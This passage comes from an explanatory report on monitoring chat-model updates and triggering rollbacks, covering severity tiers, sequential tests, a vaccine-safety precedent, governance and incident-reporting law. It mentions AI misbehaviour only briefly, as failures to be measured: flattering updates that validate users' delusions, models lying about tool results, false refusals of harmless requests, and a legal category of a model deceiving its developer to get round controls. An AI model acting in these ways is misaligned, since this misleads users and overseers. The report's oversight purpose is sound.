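| Harassment | 56.0 | 63.4 | +7.4 | 10 | +74 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 39.0 | +21.1 | 10 | +211 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 32.1 | +19.5 | 10 | +195 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | −9.1 | 100 | −910 |
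| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 12.3 | +5.1 | 100 | +510 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 3.7 | −1.4 | 100 | −140 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 4.6 | +3.7 | 100 | +370 |
| Total | | | | | about +506 |

With a weight of 100 on the gravest failures, the update worsens the score by about 506 points, or 10%. If someone raises that weight to 1,000 to take those failures more seriously, the update instead improves the score by about 1,024 points. The higher weight makes the update look safer, even though sexual content involving minors rose by 71% and extremist replies became about five times as common.

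The score flips because help with violent crime fell by 9.1 per 100,000, slightly more than the combined rise of 8.8 in sexual content involving minors and extremism. Self-harm failures also fell, so the four gravest categories together are down by 1.7. Giving this group more weight makes that small fall count for more, and above a weight of about 400 it outweighs the rises in the other five categories. Someone who wanted to keep the update could therefore argue for a higher weight and appear to be putting safety first.

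The fall of 1.7 could also easily be due to chance. Even if the company had graded 700,000 replies from each model, chance would typically move the group's total by about 3 per 100,000. At a weight of 1,000, that is more than 3,000 points, three times the apparent improvement. Any score weighted this way has the same weakness, because the largest weights usually go to the rarest failures, whose rates are the hardest to measure.

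A company rarely has to choose one of these two models forever. It can usually keep the improvement on violent crime while it repairs the rest, so it needs to know which categories got worse. There is still some case for letting harms offset each other, because the people a violent criminal might have hurt matter as much as anyone else, and a company that did have to choose permanently would need some way to compare the totals.

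### Sorting failures into tiers

A company can sort failures into severity tiers and test each kind of failure separately, so that a rise in one kind gets a response even if others have fallen.

Drug regulators require different amounts of evidence for different events. eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the US rule on reporting possible dangers in drug trials, accepts a single case if the event is uncommon and strongly associated with drugs, such as certain liver injuries. For other uncommon events, such as a ruptured tendon, it requires one or more cases. Events that are common in these patients even without the drug count only if an analysis of the whole trial shows that they happen more often with the drug than in a control group. A drug company has 15 days to report a serious and unexpected suspected reaction, or seven if it was fatal or life-threatening.

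The rule therefore depends on both how serious an event is and how often it would happen without the drug, which makes sense for chat models too. One reply with working instructions for a nerve agent is strong evidence of a problem if the old model almost never wrote one, but one more invented citation is not evidence against the update.

Companies also need a definition of severity. The UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, reproduced in Shift's *Pillar 2*, base severity on "scale, scope and irremediable character". Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* lists factors including scale, duration, affected populations, the technology's contribution and likelihood. For a rollback trigger, the definition should exclude likelihood, because the trigger already measures how often a failure occurs and including likelihood would count frequency twice.

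Whether the harm can be undone probably matters most. A suicide is irreversible, whereas a user can check and correct a made-up fact. The next most important factor is how many people one failure can hurt, including people who never use the chatbot, such as victims of a crime it helped plan. The same words can also be more serious for some readers than for others. Extravagant praise for a business plan might amuse one user but push another, who is in a manic episode, into spending all their savings. Finally, the company should consider how much the model added to what the user could already do. Solving the step on which a would-be poisoner was stuck adds far more than repeating a warning from a cleaning product's label.

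The drug rule defines a serious event mostly by its outcome, such as death, hospitalization or lasting incapacity. A chat company seldom learns the outcome, so it has to judge a reply by what could plausibly follow from it, which leaves more room for disagreement. It also has to judge each reply individually, because a broad category such as self-harm can cover both a clumsy answer to a novelist and encouragement to a user in crisis.

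A simple scheme might have three tiers.

| Tier | Examples | What sets off a response | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravest | Encouraging a suicidal user to act; usable help with a weapon that could kill many people | Every confirmed case | Urgent review of the case |
| Grave | Sexual content involving minors; support for extremist causes; reinforcing delusions | A sensitive sequential test, with an alarm level of 20 | Stop widening the rollout and review |
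| Common and mild | Fabricated facts; lying about tool results | A strict sequential test, with an alarm level of 1,000 | Investigate and repair; roll back if the rise is large |

Suppose the company tracks four grave categories and ten mild ones. Each grave category can raise a false alarm on at most 5% of harmless updates, and each mild one on at most 0.1%, so at most 21% of harmless updates would raise a false alarm. Nearly all of these false alarms would be in the grave tier, where the first response is only a pause. In return, the company would catch a rise from 2.4 to 9.4 per 100,000 in a grave category after about 51,000 graded replies, instead of the roughly 118,000 it would need at the mild tier's alarm level of 1,000.

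In the bottom tier, a stricter threshold delays an alarm only slightly because evidence about common failures builds up quickly. For the rise in lying about tool results, a test designed to detect a tripling would pass an alarm level of 1,000 after about 7,100 graded replies, only 2,400 more than it would take to pass 100. The greater risk is an alarm over something trivial, because with enough traffic even a 2% rise in fabricated facts will become statistically clear. The company should therefore write down a rise it will tolerate, perhaps 10%, and test whether the true rise is larger.

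Under this scheme, GPT-5.4's increases in extremism and in sexual content involving minors would each belong in the grave tier, and its drop in help with violent crime could not offset them. Reviewers would still consider that drop, because going back to GPT-5.2 would bring back about nine replies per 100,000 that help with violent crime. They might decide to keep GPT-5.4 and add a filter for the other two categories. A weighted sum can help them decide, as long as they can also see the separate rates.

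### Grading more of the traffic for graver failures

The share of replies a company grades should also depend on severity, because grading fewer replies lets a failure reach more people before the alarm goes off.

When the failure rate rises from 2.4 to 9.4 per 100,000 replies, as in the earlier example, an alarm set at the original level of 100 needs about 79,000 graded replies to go off. If the company grades every reply, the update will have produced about six more failures by then than the old model would have. If it grades 1%, the update has to write 7.9 million replies first, including about 550 extra failures.

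Common failures produce a similar number of extra bad replies before the alarm. A rise from 65 to 206.8 per 100,000 in lying about tool results sets off the alarm after about 4,700 graded replies. At 1% coverage, the model will have written 470,000 replies by then, including about 670 extra lies. A rare failure takes far longer to detect, but it also occurs less often in the meantime, so rarity alone is little reason to grade more replies. Severity is a stronger reason, because 550 extra pieces of sexual content involving minors are much worse than 670 false claims about a web search.

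If the company grades a share s of replies, the expected harm before the alarm is proportional to severity / s, since halving the coverage doubles the wait. The cost of routine grading is proportional to s. The total of the two has the form

a × severity / s + b × s

where a and b are constants, and it is lowest when s = √(a × severity / b). The best coverage therefore rises with the square root of the severity. If 1% is right for a mild fault, a failure 100 times as severe deserves 10%, and one 10,000 times as severe deserves all of the traffic. The constants are hard to estimate, but the formula at least shows that grading the same 1% for every category is a mistake.

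Coverage matters even more when a single case is the trigger. At 1% coverage, a rule to review every confirmed case would lead to a review of only about one in 100 of the gravest failures, because the rest never reach a grader. The company should screen all replies for these failures. The method that takes the least computation is to run a fast classifier on every reply and send what it flags to a stricter grader. For the middle tier, the company can sample more heavily from the conversations in which a failure is most likely. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for estimating very rare failures before a release, with a correction afterwards for the uneven sample.

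### The vaccine that regulators paused

Since 2005, US health agencies have used sequential tests to look for rare harms from new vaccines. They had learned from RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Regulators licensed it in August 1998, and within a year they had to decide whether weak but worrying evidence justified stopping its use.

The worry was intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another and blocks it. According to *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a 1999 report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, trials before licensing had found five cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 controls. The difference was not statistically significant, but an advisory committee asked for intussusception to be monitored after the launch. Similarly, if testers are uneasy about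 the tone of a chat model update and the company releases it anyway, the company can monitor a specific measure of that concern.

By July 1999, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception after vaccination, no more than would be expected by chance. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and at the usual rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year, 14 to 16 of them would develop the condition in the week after a dose even if the vaccine had no effect. But doctors report only some of the cases they see, so the real number was probably higher. Early data from a health plan in northern California put the rate in the week after vaccination at 5.7 times the normal one, although this estimate rested on a single case and had an uncertainty range of 0.7 to 50 times. Data from Minnesota gave a similar rate.

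CDC said none of this was conclusive but recommended postponing vaccination on 16 July, according to *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. More data would arrive within months, and the rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country, so few infants would fall ill because of the delay. In terms of the cost rule, p was far from certain, but C was very small. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* reports that on 22 October, after reviewing better data, the advisory committee concluded that the risk was real and permanently withdrew its recommendation.

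*Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) reports that later studies found the risk was more than 20 times normal between three and 14 days after vaccination. More than 500,000 infants had received the vaccine by the time it left the market. At the usual estimate of one extra case per 10,000 infants, that is about 50 extra cases. Continuing to vaccinate while waiting for conclusive data would have caused more.

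CDC warned that the decision to withdraw RotaShield in the United States might not apply where rotavirus did more harm. The disease killed a few dozen children a year in the United States, but about 500,000 a year in Africa and Asia. Bhan and Green (2011), in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, call the withdrawal prudent for the United States but argue that the failure to test and use RotaShield further in poorer countries may have led to millions of deaths. According to *Global epidemiology of vaccine-associated intussusception in children and adolescents, 1968 to 2024*, two later rotavirus vaccines also cause intussusception, in about one or two infants per 100,000, yet the World Health Organization recommends both. So even one well-understood injury has no single acceptable rate. A chat company should likewise ask whether a rollback would harm some users much more than others, for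 instance because the update had greatly improved answers in their language.

### How far the precedent applies

After RotaShield, CDC and a group of US health plans built a system that checks new vaccines every week. Davis explains that their first sequential test was designed to detect a rise of a fixed size, so it could miss a smaller one. The statistician Martin Kulldorff solved this with maxSPRT, which estimates the size of the rise from the data. Users choose only the false-alarm rate and the maximum length of monitoring. The test is still in use, for example in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*.

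The system raised ten alarms in three years of monitoring. One led to a change in national vaccine policy. The other nine had causes such as data errors or changes in how doctors recorded diagnoses, and investigators dismissed most of these alarms fairly quickly. That record would be hard to accept in a rollback trigger, but it is quite good for a trigger that starts a review. The ten investigations were worthwhile if the harm prevented by the one real discovery outweighed the total effort they took.

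In *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025) reviewed 18 recent studies that used this kind of monitoring. The researchers work for Pfizer, which makes vaccines, but they acknowledge the method's limits. It has little power to detect small rises in rare conditions soon after a launch. The first people to get a vaccine also tend to be at higher risk than later recipients. For instance, monitoring of the shingles vaccine Shingrix at first showed five times the normal risk of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, but the higher risk did not last. Random assignment gives chat companies an advantage because it makes the early users of the new and old models comparable. Chat companies also get their data at once, whereas some of the vaccine studies waited 12 weeks for complete medical records.

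In other ways, the precedent fits chat models badly. Gandhi and colleagues found no studies that applied the method to medicines other than vaccines. They suggest this is partly because a vaccine is a brief exposure whose side effects mostly appear within a known period. People use a chatbot for months, and some of the harm, such as growing dependence, may also take months to appear. Sequential monitoring is therefore much better suited to detecting bad replies, which a grader can identify immediately, than slow changes in people's lives.

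Vaccine monitors also count diagnoses made by doctors who have examined the patient, whereas a chat company counts replies that a grader considers dangerous and usually can't tell whether they hurt anyone. Graders' decisions can also change on appeal. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that sequential tests usually assume that earlier data stay the same. If experts clear a reply a week after the grader flagged it, the test has already counted a failure that did not happen. A company can reduce this problem by waiting for the stricter review before it counts a case, though this causes a short delay.

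Independence is the hardest feature to copy, since a chat company employs both the people who build the model and the people who monitor it. Davis considers it essential that investigators can pursue an alarm without outside influence, because their findings can cost a manufacturer a great deal of money.

### Are severity weights arbitrary?

Every trigger involves a judgement about how bad each failure is relative to the others, even if it treats them all as equal. That judgement is uncertain, since nobody knows whether one reply that encourages suicide is 100 or 10,000 times as bad as an invented fact. The unweighted sum of the nine rates rises by about 243 failures per 100,000 under GPT-5.4, and 81% of that rise comes from fabricated facts and lying about tool results. An unweighted total would therefore hardly respond to other failures.

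The answer also doesn't need to be precise. If H is 25, 50 or 100 times C, the threshold is 3.8%, 2% or 1%, and in all three cases the company should act on weak evidence. In the running example, doubling the alarm level delays the alarm by about 12,000 graded replies. If the company grades every reply, the update produces less than one extra failure during that delay. People who disagree about severity by a factor of two would therefore act at nearly the same time. A disagreement by a factor of 100 matters, but it is much easier to settle.

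A company can get usable numbers by asking its experts how many needless rollbacks they would accept to prevent one release with a given fault. The answer is H / C. It would be sensible to ask people outside the product team as well, such as clinicians for failures involving mental health. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* uses a similar method, estimating clinicians' thresholds from how they weigh the harms of acting and not acting.

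Teams should set the thresholds before the results come in. Djulbegovic and colleagues gave 41 people, nearly all of them practising physicians, descriptions of patients who might have a blood clot in the lung or a relapse of leukaemia. Fewer chose to treat as the benefit of treatment shrank relative to its harm, as the rule predicts. But although the participants had been told the probability above which treatment was justified, a model that included intuition and anticipated regret predicted their choices better than the calculation alone. An executive about to withdraw a popular update will feel some anticipated regret too. As with the nine rates, someone who picks the weights after seeing the results can often get the verdict they prefer.

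Tiers need less precision than weights, but they still require judgement. Replies that encourage emotional reliance rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Whether that increase should stop a rollout depends on whether the company puts such replies in the grave tier or the mild one, and reasonable people will disagree about which tier is right. Bhan and Green make a similar point about vaccines. The data show the number of injuries per 100,000 infants, but it is "not obvious" where the limit should be.

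### Would single cases stop every release?

Severity-based thresholds would cause too many rollbacks if the top tier were too broad and every case in it triggered one. The four categories with a weight of 100 had a combined rate of 38.2 per 100,000 under GPT-5.2, or about one case in every 2,600 graded replies. A rule that withdrew an update at the first case would withdraw practically every update, and the old model would have failed it too.

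The top tier therefore has to be narrow. The European Medicines Agency keeps a list of conditions that are inherently serious and often caused by medicines, and EMA's *Signal management* says that reports of these conditions get special attention "irrespective of statistical criteria". The list leaves out conditions that are common in the general population. A chat company can apply the same test by first checking how often the old model's responses meet its top-tier definitions. If there are several confirmed cases a day, a single case is little evidence about the update, and the company should also run a sensitive sequential test on that failure. It still has to deal with each case for the sake of the people involved.

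A case in the top tier should also start a review, which will often end without a rollback. After a report about a medicine, European regulators may decide that no action is necessary, ask for more data, change the product information or impose urgent restrictions. In 2005, US agencies received reports that several adolescents had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome after receiving Menactra, a new meningitis vaccine. The weekly monitoring showed no increase in the condition. Davis acknowledges that the numbers were still small, but they were reassuring enough for vaccination to continue while the agencies planned a larger study.

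Reviewers can often find out quickly whether an update made a dangerous reply more likely by replaying the conversation with both models. If the new model repeats the reply in 30 of 1,000 replays and the old model never does in 1,000, the update is almost certainly worse in that situation, and reviewers still need to estimate how often such situations arise. If both models produce the reply about equally often, a rollback would not help, and the company needs a filter or some other repair that works on both.

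Replaying the prompt on the old model also protects the company against people who try to trigger the alarm on purpose. Many users enjoy provoking chatbots into saying terrible things, and someone who knew that one bad reply could freeze a release might work hard to get one. If the old model also gives a bad reply to the same prompt, the reply is no evidence against the update, but if only the new model does, the company has learned something important about the update, whatever the user's motive.

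## Who acts on an alarm, and what does a rollback cost?

A full rollback is the strongest of several responses to an alarm. The weaker ones work faster and disrupt fewer people, but each leaves part of the problem in place. Some can safely start without human approval, while others need someone to read the model's replies first.

### From a pause to a full rollback

Suppose a chatbot writes 50 million replies a day, and an update raises the rate of one serious failure from 2.4 to 9.4 per 100,000 replies. The new model then produces 3,500 extra failures a day.

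The mildest response is to pause the rollout. A pause takes effect at once and does little harm if the alarm is false, but it is possible only before full release. Users who already have the update also keep it, so if the rollout is paused at 5% of users, the chatbot still produces 175 extra failures a day.

An edit to the system prompt can, within hours, help everyone who uses the chat product. OpenAI made one on the Sunday night before it began to roll back GPT-4o, and it quickly reduced much of the harm. But the model stays the same, so the fault may reappear in situations the new instruction doesn't cover. A hurried instruction can also do damage. Even after weeks of testing, Anthropic's limit on the length of Claude Code's answers made the product worse. A patch to the chat product also doesn't protect people who use the same model through other companies' software, which has its own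 prompts.

A patch also complicates measurement, because the patched model is in effect a new version. The company should start a new sequential test for it. Otherwise, failures from before the patch will count against the patched model and make a successful patch look worse than it is.

The company can also route sensitive conversations to another model. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it was sending some of these to safer models. It estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thinking, or 50 in every 100,000. A router with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would redirect 45 of those 50 messages and about 1,000 others. That many false positives would be unacceptable in a rollback trigger, but they matter much less in routing because users whose messages go to the wrong model still get an answer. The five messages the router misses still go to the faulty model,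 as do all the conversations nobody thought of as sensitive. Routing is fast only if the company has already built the router. The company should also tell users about the switch, since some ChatGPT users suspected in August 2025 that OpenAI was quietly giving them a weaker model.

If a fault mostly affects one group of users, such as those who write in a particular language, the company can return only that group to the old model. Everyone else keeps the update's benefits, but the company must know who is affected. When Anthropic found its token-selection bug in September 2025, it rolled back the code for Claude Haiku 3.5 eight days before the code for Opus 3. A company that returns only some users should therefore keep looking for the fault among the rest.

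Returning everyone to the old model is the most thorough response and often the slowest. Slack aims to reverse a bad software change within ten minutes, but OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the old GPT-4o without destabilising the service. Capacity is probably one difficulty, because a company that has kept the old model running for only 5% of its traffic needs 20 times as much capacity to serve everyone. A complete rollback also won't help if the fault lies outside the model. When xAI had that problem with Grok, it disabled the bot.

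A company can edit the prompt to reduce failures quickly, then roll back the update to eliminate them. If the update in the example has reached everyone, it causes 3,500 extra failures a day, and about 1,750 more occur during a rollback that moves users back evenly over 24 hours. A prompt edit that immediately halves the extra failures reduces this to about 875. OpenAI was therefore sensible to edit the prompt first and roll back second in April 2025.

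### Which alarms can act alone

The main argument for automating rollbacks is speed. If the alarm goes off at night after full release and nobody looks at it for eight hours, users receive almost 1,200 extra failures. Slack's gains from automatic rollbacks also support automation.

It is usually hard to tell from a chat model's alarm what caused it. The fault might be in the model, the prompt or a filter, and the old version might have it too. A pause is reasonable in all these cases, so it can be automatic even if false alarms are fairly common. To choose between a patch and a rollback, someone normally has to read the replies and try the same prompts on both models.

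Server errors can trigger an automatic full rollback, because they are unambiguous and the company can quickly check whether the rollback worked. A rise in confirmed grave failures relative to a control arm can trigger an automatic pause. Thumbs-down ratings, complaints and refusals should prompt a human review, since each can rise after a change that helps people. Engagement needs even more interpretation and should never trigger a rollback by itself. A single case in the gravest tier also needs a reviewer, however urgent, because a user may have provoked it on purpose.

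For grave failures, a company can get most of the speed of automation and keep human judgement. The alarm pauses the rollout and schedules a rollback for an hour later, which reviewers can cancel. If nobody responds to an alarm at 3 a.m., users go back to the old model at 4. This rule cuts the number of extra failures before the rollback begins from almost 1,200 to about 150. One reviewer should not be able to clear the alarm alone, since even clinicians often disagree about such replies.

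Slack moved to automatic rollbacks gradually. It spent a quarter building automatic monitoring, then another checking that the alerts matched real harm to customers while engineers still did rollbacks by hand. It then automated the rollbacks. A chat company has fewer chances to test its alarms this way. After ten sound releases without a false alarm, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%.

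A company can learn its false-alarm rate faster by comparing two random groups of users who both have the old model. Every alarm in such a comparison is false. If 300 independent comparisons produce no alarms, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. But these comparisons won't show false alarms caused by a new model's writing style, which is another reason to have reviewers.

Staff also need to practice rollbacks. Slack found that its staff put off using its rollback tools because they were afraid of making an incident worse. It responded with repeated training, with the message "Just roll back!", and recommends using the tools often. A chat company could rehearse on its own employees' accounts, which would also show how long a rollback takes.

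### When the product team wants to keep the update

A popular update is hard to withdraw, particularly if its fault is part of what makes it popular. Commercial pressure at OpenAI continued after the company withdrew HH, the flattering GPT-4o update. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and that the company aimed to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Someone responsible for meeting a target like that should not decide whether to withdraw an update that brings people back.

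The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) offers a partial model. Companies that make general-purpose AI (GPAI) can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. One way for a signatory to meet the code's rules on responsibility is to assign the monitoring of serious risks to an executive who doesn't run research or product development. But under the same arrangement, the executives who run those activities, such as the head of product, manage the response to serious incidents. For rollbacks, a company should go further and give both the monitoring and the decision to a named person outside the product team, with a deputy for nights and holidays.

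Such a person may be too cautious, because they are likely to be blamed for a harmful update that stays live but not for improvements that users lose in a rollback. The product team should therefore be able to make a written case against a rollback, with evidence of what users would lose. The company should settle the thresholds before launch, when neither side knows which result it will need to defend.

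No internal rule can fully prevent a chief executive from overruling the decision, but the rule can at least require a written record of who overrode the alarm, on what evidence and for how long. An override might last 24 hours, after which the rollback goes ahead unless the executive renews it. Signatories to the code are already expected to keep records of key decisions about serious risks and show them to the EU's AI Office on request.

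The company can also use these records to check its own judgement. Suppose executives override 20 alarms in two years, all for failures where the company had agreed to roll back at a 2% chance of a real regression. If eight of those alarms (40%) turn out to have flagged real regressions, the executives have been far too willing to override.

### What going back costs

The version restored by a rollback may have the same fault. The March version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored in April 2025, was also too flattering. Before a launch, a company should test the version it would roll back to, and preferably one or two older ones, for every serious kind of fault. It can then choose the most recent version without the fault, instead of discovering the problem after moving all users to it.

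A rollback also removes whatever the update had fixed. According to OpenAI, engineers often test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one model. Once training has combined them, engineers can't simply switch one off. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update to GPT-5 cut bad replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. Withdrawing that update over an unrelated fault would have almost tripled bad replies in those conversations. Smaller releases reduce this problem but mean more releases to monitor. Changes to prompts, filters and routers are easier to separate, so a company should give each its own switch.

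A rollback disrupts users more the longer they have had the new model. Most people have barely noticed it after a few days, but after several months some have rebuilt their work around it or become attached to it. Withdrawing it suddenly can then cause the kind of grief that followed the updates to Replika and ChatGPT. A company that suspects a fault should therefore investigate early, while going back is still easy. If it has to withdraw a model late, it can give users notice, unless the fault is too dangerous to leave in place.

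Rolling back an update doesn't undo harm it has already caused, such as a user stopping medication on the chatbot's advice. The company can contact the people who received the worst replies, but only if it can identify them. If it graded 1% of replies, it will have found only about 1% of the worst ones. It can look for more by running the grader over saved conversations, as far as its privacy rules allow.

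The withdrawn model's replies also stay in people's chat histories. When a user returns to a conversation in which that model endorsed a delusion, the old model reads the endorsement and may continue to support the delusion. Saved memories could spread the problem to new conversations. For the most serious faults, the company could start affected users on a fresh conversation and remove memories that the faulty model created, after telling them why.

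A fault can also persist inside the company after a rollback, as ChatGPT's goblins carried over into GPT-5.5. Engineers should keep a faulty model's replies out of later training but save a copy for the investigation, because no new examples will come in once everyone is back on the old model.

### When the company has to tell the authorities

An alarm may also start a legal deadline. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The code of practice sets the specific deadlines, which run from when a signatory learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved in the incident.

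| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A rise in bad replies alone is usually not reportable, because nobody yet knows whether it hurt anyone. But signatories also have to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, the press and social media. If one of these links a death to the chatbot, the ten-day reporting period begins, even if the company has already rolled back the update.

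The duty to report continues after the rollback. While an incident is unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must include a root-cause analysis that covers the user's inputs and the model's outputs, so the company needs to preserve both before it changes anything. It must keep its records for at least five years. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates the official form to 4 November 2025. According to the Commission, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

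The code can also make a rollback quicker than a repair. If a deliberate change materially undermines the case that a model's risks are acceptable, the signatory has to complete a new risk assessment before releasing the changed model. The earlier version should already have one.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and can restrict access to a model or fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act covered an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but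 may not cover future ones.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) is much narrower. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, who must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

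The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is a death or injury caused by loss of control of the model. The second is a death or injury caused by someone gaining access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as certain dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

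A flattering update like HH would probably meet none of these definitions, even if a user died after the chatbot had encouraged them. Under the EU code, the company would have to report the same death within ten days if it had good reason to suspect its model was involved. Lying to users about a web search would not count in California either, because the deception has to target the developer.

This may change. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* asked for advice on extending the definition to more loss-of-control incidents. The governor's office announced the resulting recommendations on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would expand incident reporting, require companies to have verified ways of shutting down their models, and let the state order a shutdown in an emergency, but they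 are not yet law. New York and Illinois have frameworks similar to California's, according to Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, so a company should check each state's rules before launch.

California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so companies can learn little from each other's reports until the first anonymised summary, due on 1 January 2027.

### A specimen rule sheet

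**This sheet illustrates an imaginary update, with invented thresholds.** The chatbot writes 50 million replies a day. The update goes to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and then all users, with a control arm of equal size until the last step. After that, 2% of users keep the old model for six weeks.

The head of release safety, who works outside the product team, makes the final decision on every alarm. Only the chief executive can override that decision, in writing and for 24 hours at a time. The alarm relies on a sequential test, whose running total is called "evidence." If every reply is screened at the 5% stage, the alarm would typically go off about two hours after a fourfold rise in a grave failure that normally occurs 2.4 times per 100,000 replies.

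| Signal | Comparison group | Alarm level | Reviewer | Deadline | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server errors | Control arm | Error rate doubles for 5 minutes | On-call engineer, afterwards | 10 minutes | Automatic rollback |
| Safety classifier, gravest tier | Same prompt replayed on the old model | One confirmed case | Two safety reviewers, including a clinician if a user is at risk | 1 hour | Help the user if possible; roll back if the new model is clearly worse |
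| Safety classifier, grave tier | Control arm, all replies screened | Evidence of 20 in any category | Two safety reviewers | 1 hour | Automatic pause, then rollback unless both reviewers clear the alarm |
| Safety classifier, mild tier | Control arm, 1% of replies | Evidence of 1,000 for a rise above 10% | Model quality team | 3 days | Repair; roll back if the rise exceeds 50% |
| Refusals | Control arm, with harmless and harmful requests counted separately | Evidence of 100 for 20% more false refusals or 10% more harmful requests answered | Safety reviewer | 24 hours | Pause; find out whether the model or a filter is responsible |
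| Thumbs-down ratings | Control arm, per 100,000 replies within each type of use | Evidence of 100 for a rise above 10% | Two reviewers, who don't know which model wrote each reply | 24 hours | Pause; patch or roll back if the replies are worse |
| Complaints | Control arm, people complaining per 100,000 active users | Evidence of 100 for a rise above 25%, or ten reports of the same new fault | Support lead and safety reviewer | 24 hours | Replay the prompts; roll back for a serious new fault, or offer the old model to people who miss it |
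| Engagement and retention | Control arm, including people who stopped using the product | Change outside the range predicted before launch, in either direction | Analyst outside the product team | Before the next step | Hold the rollout; check for flattery and for messages sent after a goodbye |
| Expert judgement | Old model, side by side | One specific concern with examples, or vague unease from two of five testers | Head of release safety | 48 hours, and before the next step | Hold the rollout until the testers have a written answer; good ratings can't settle the matter |
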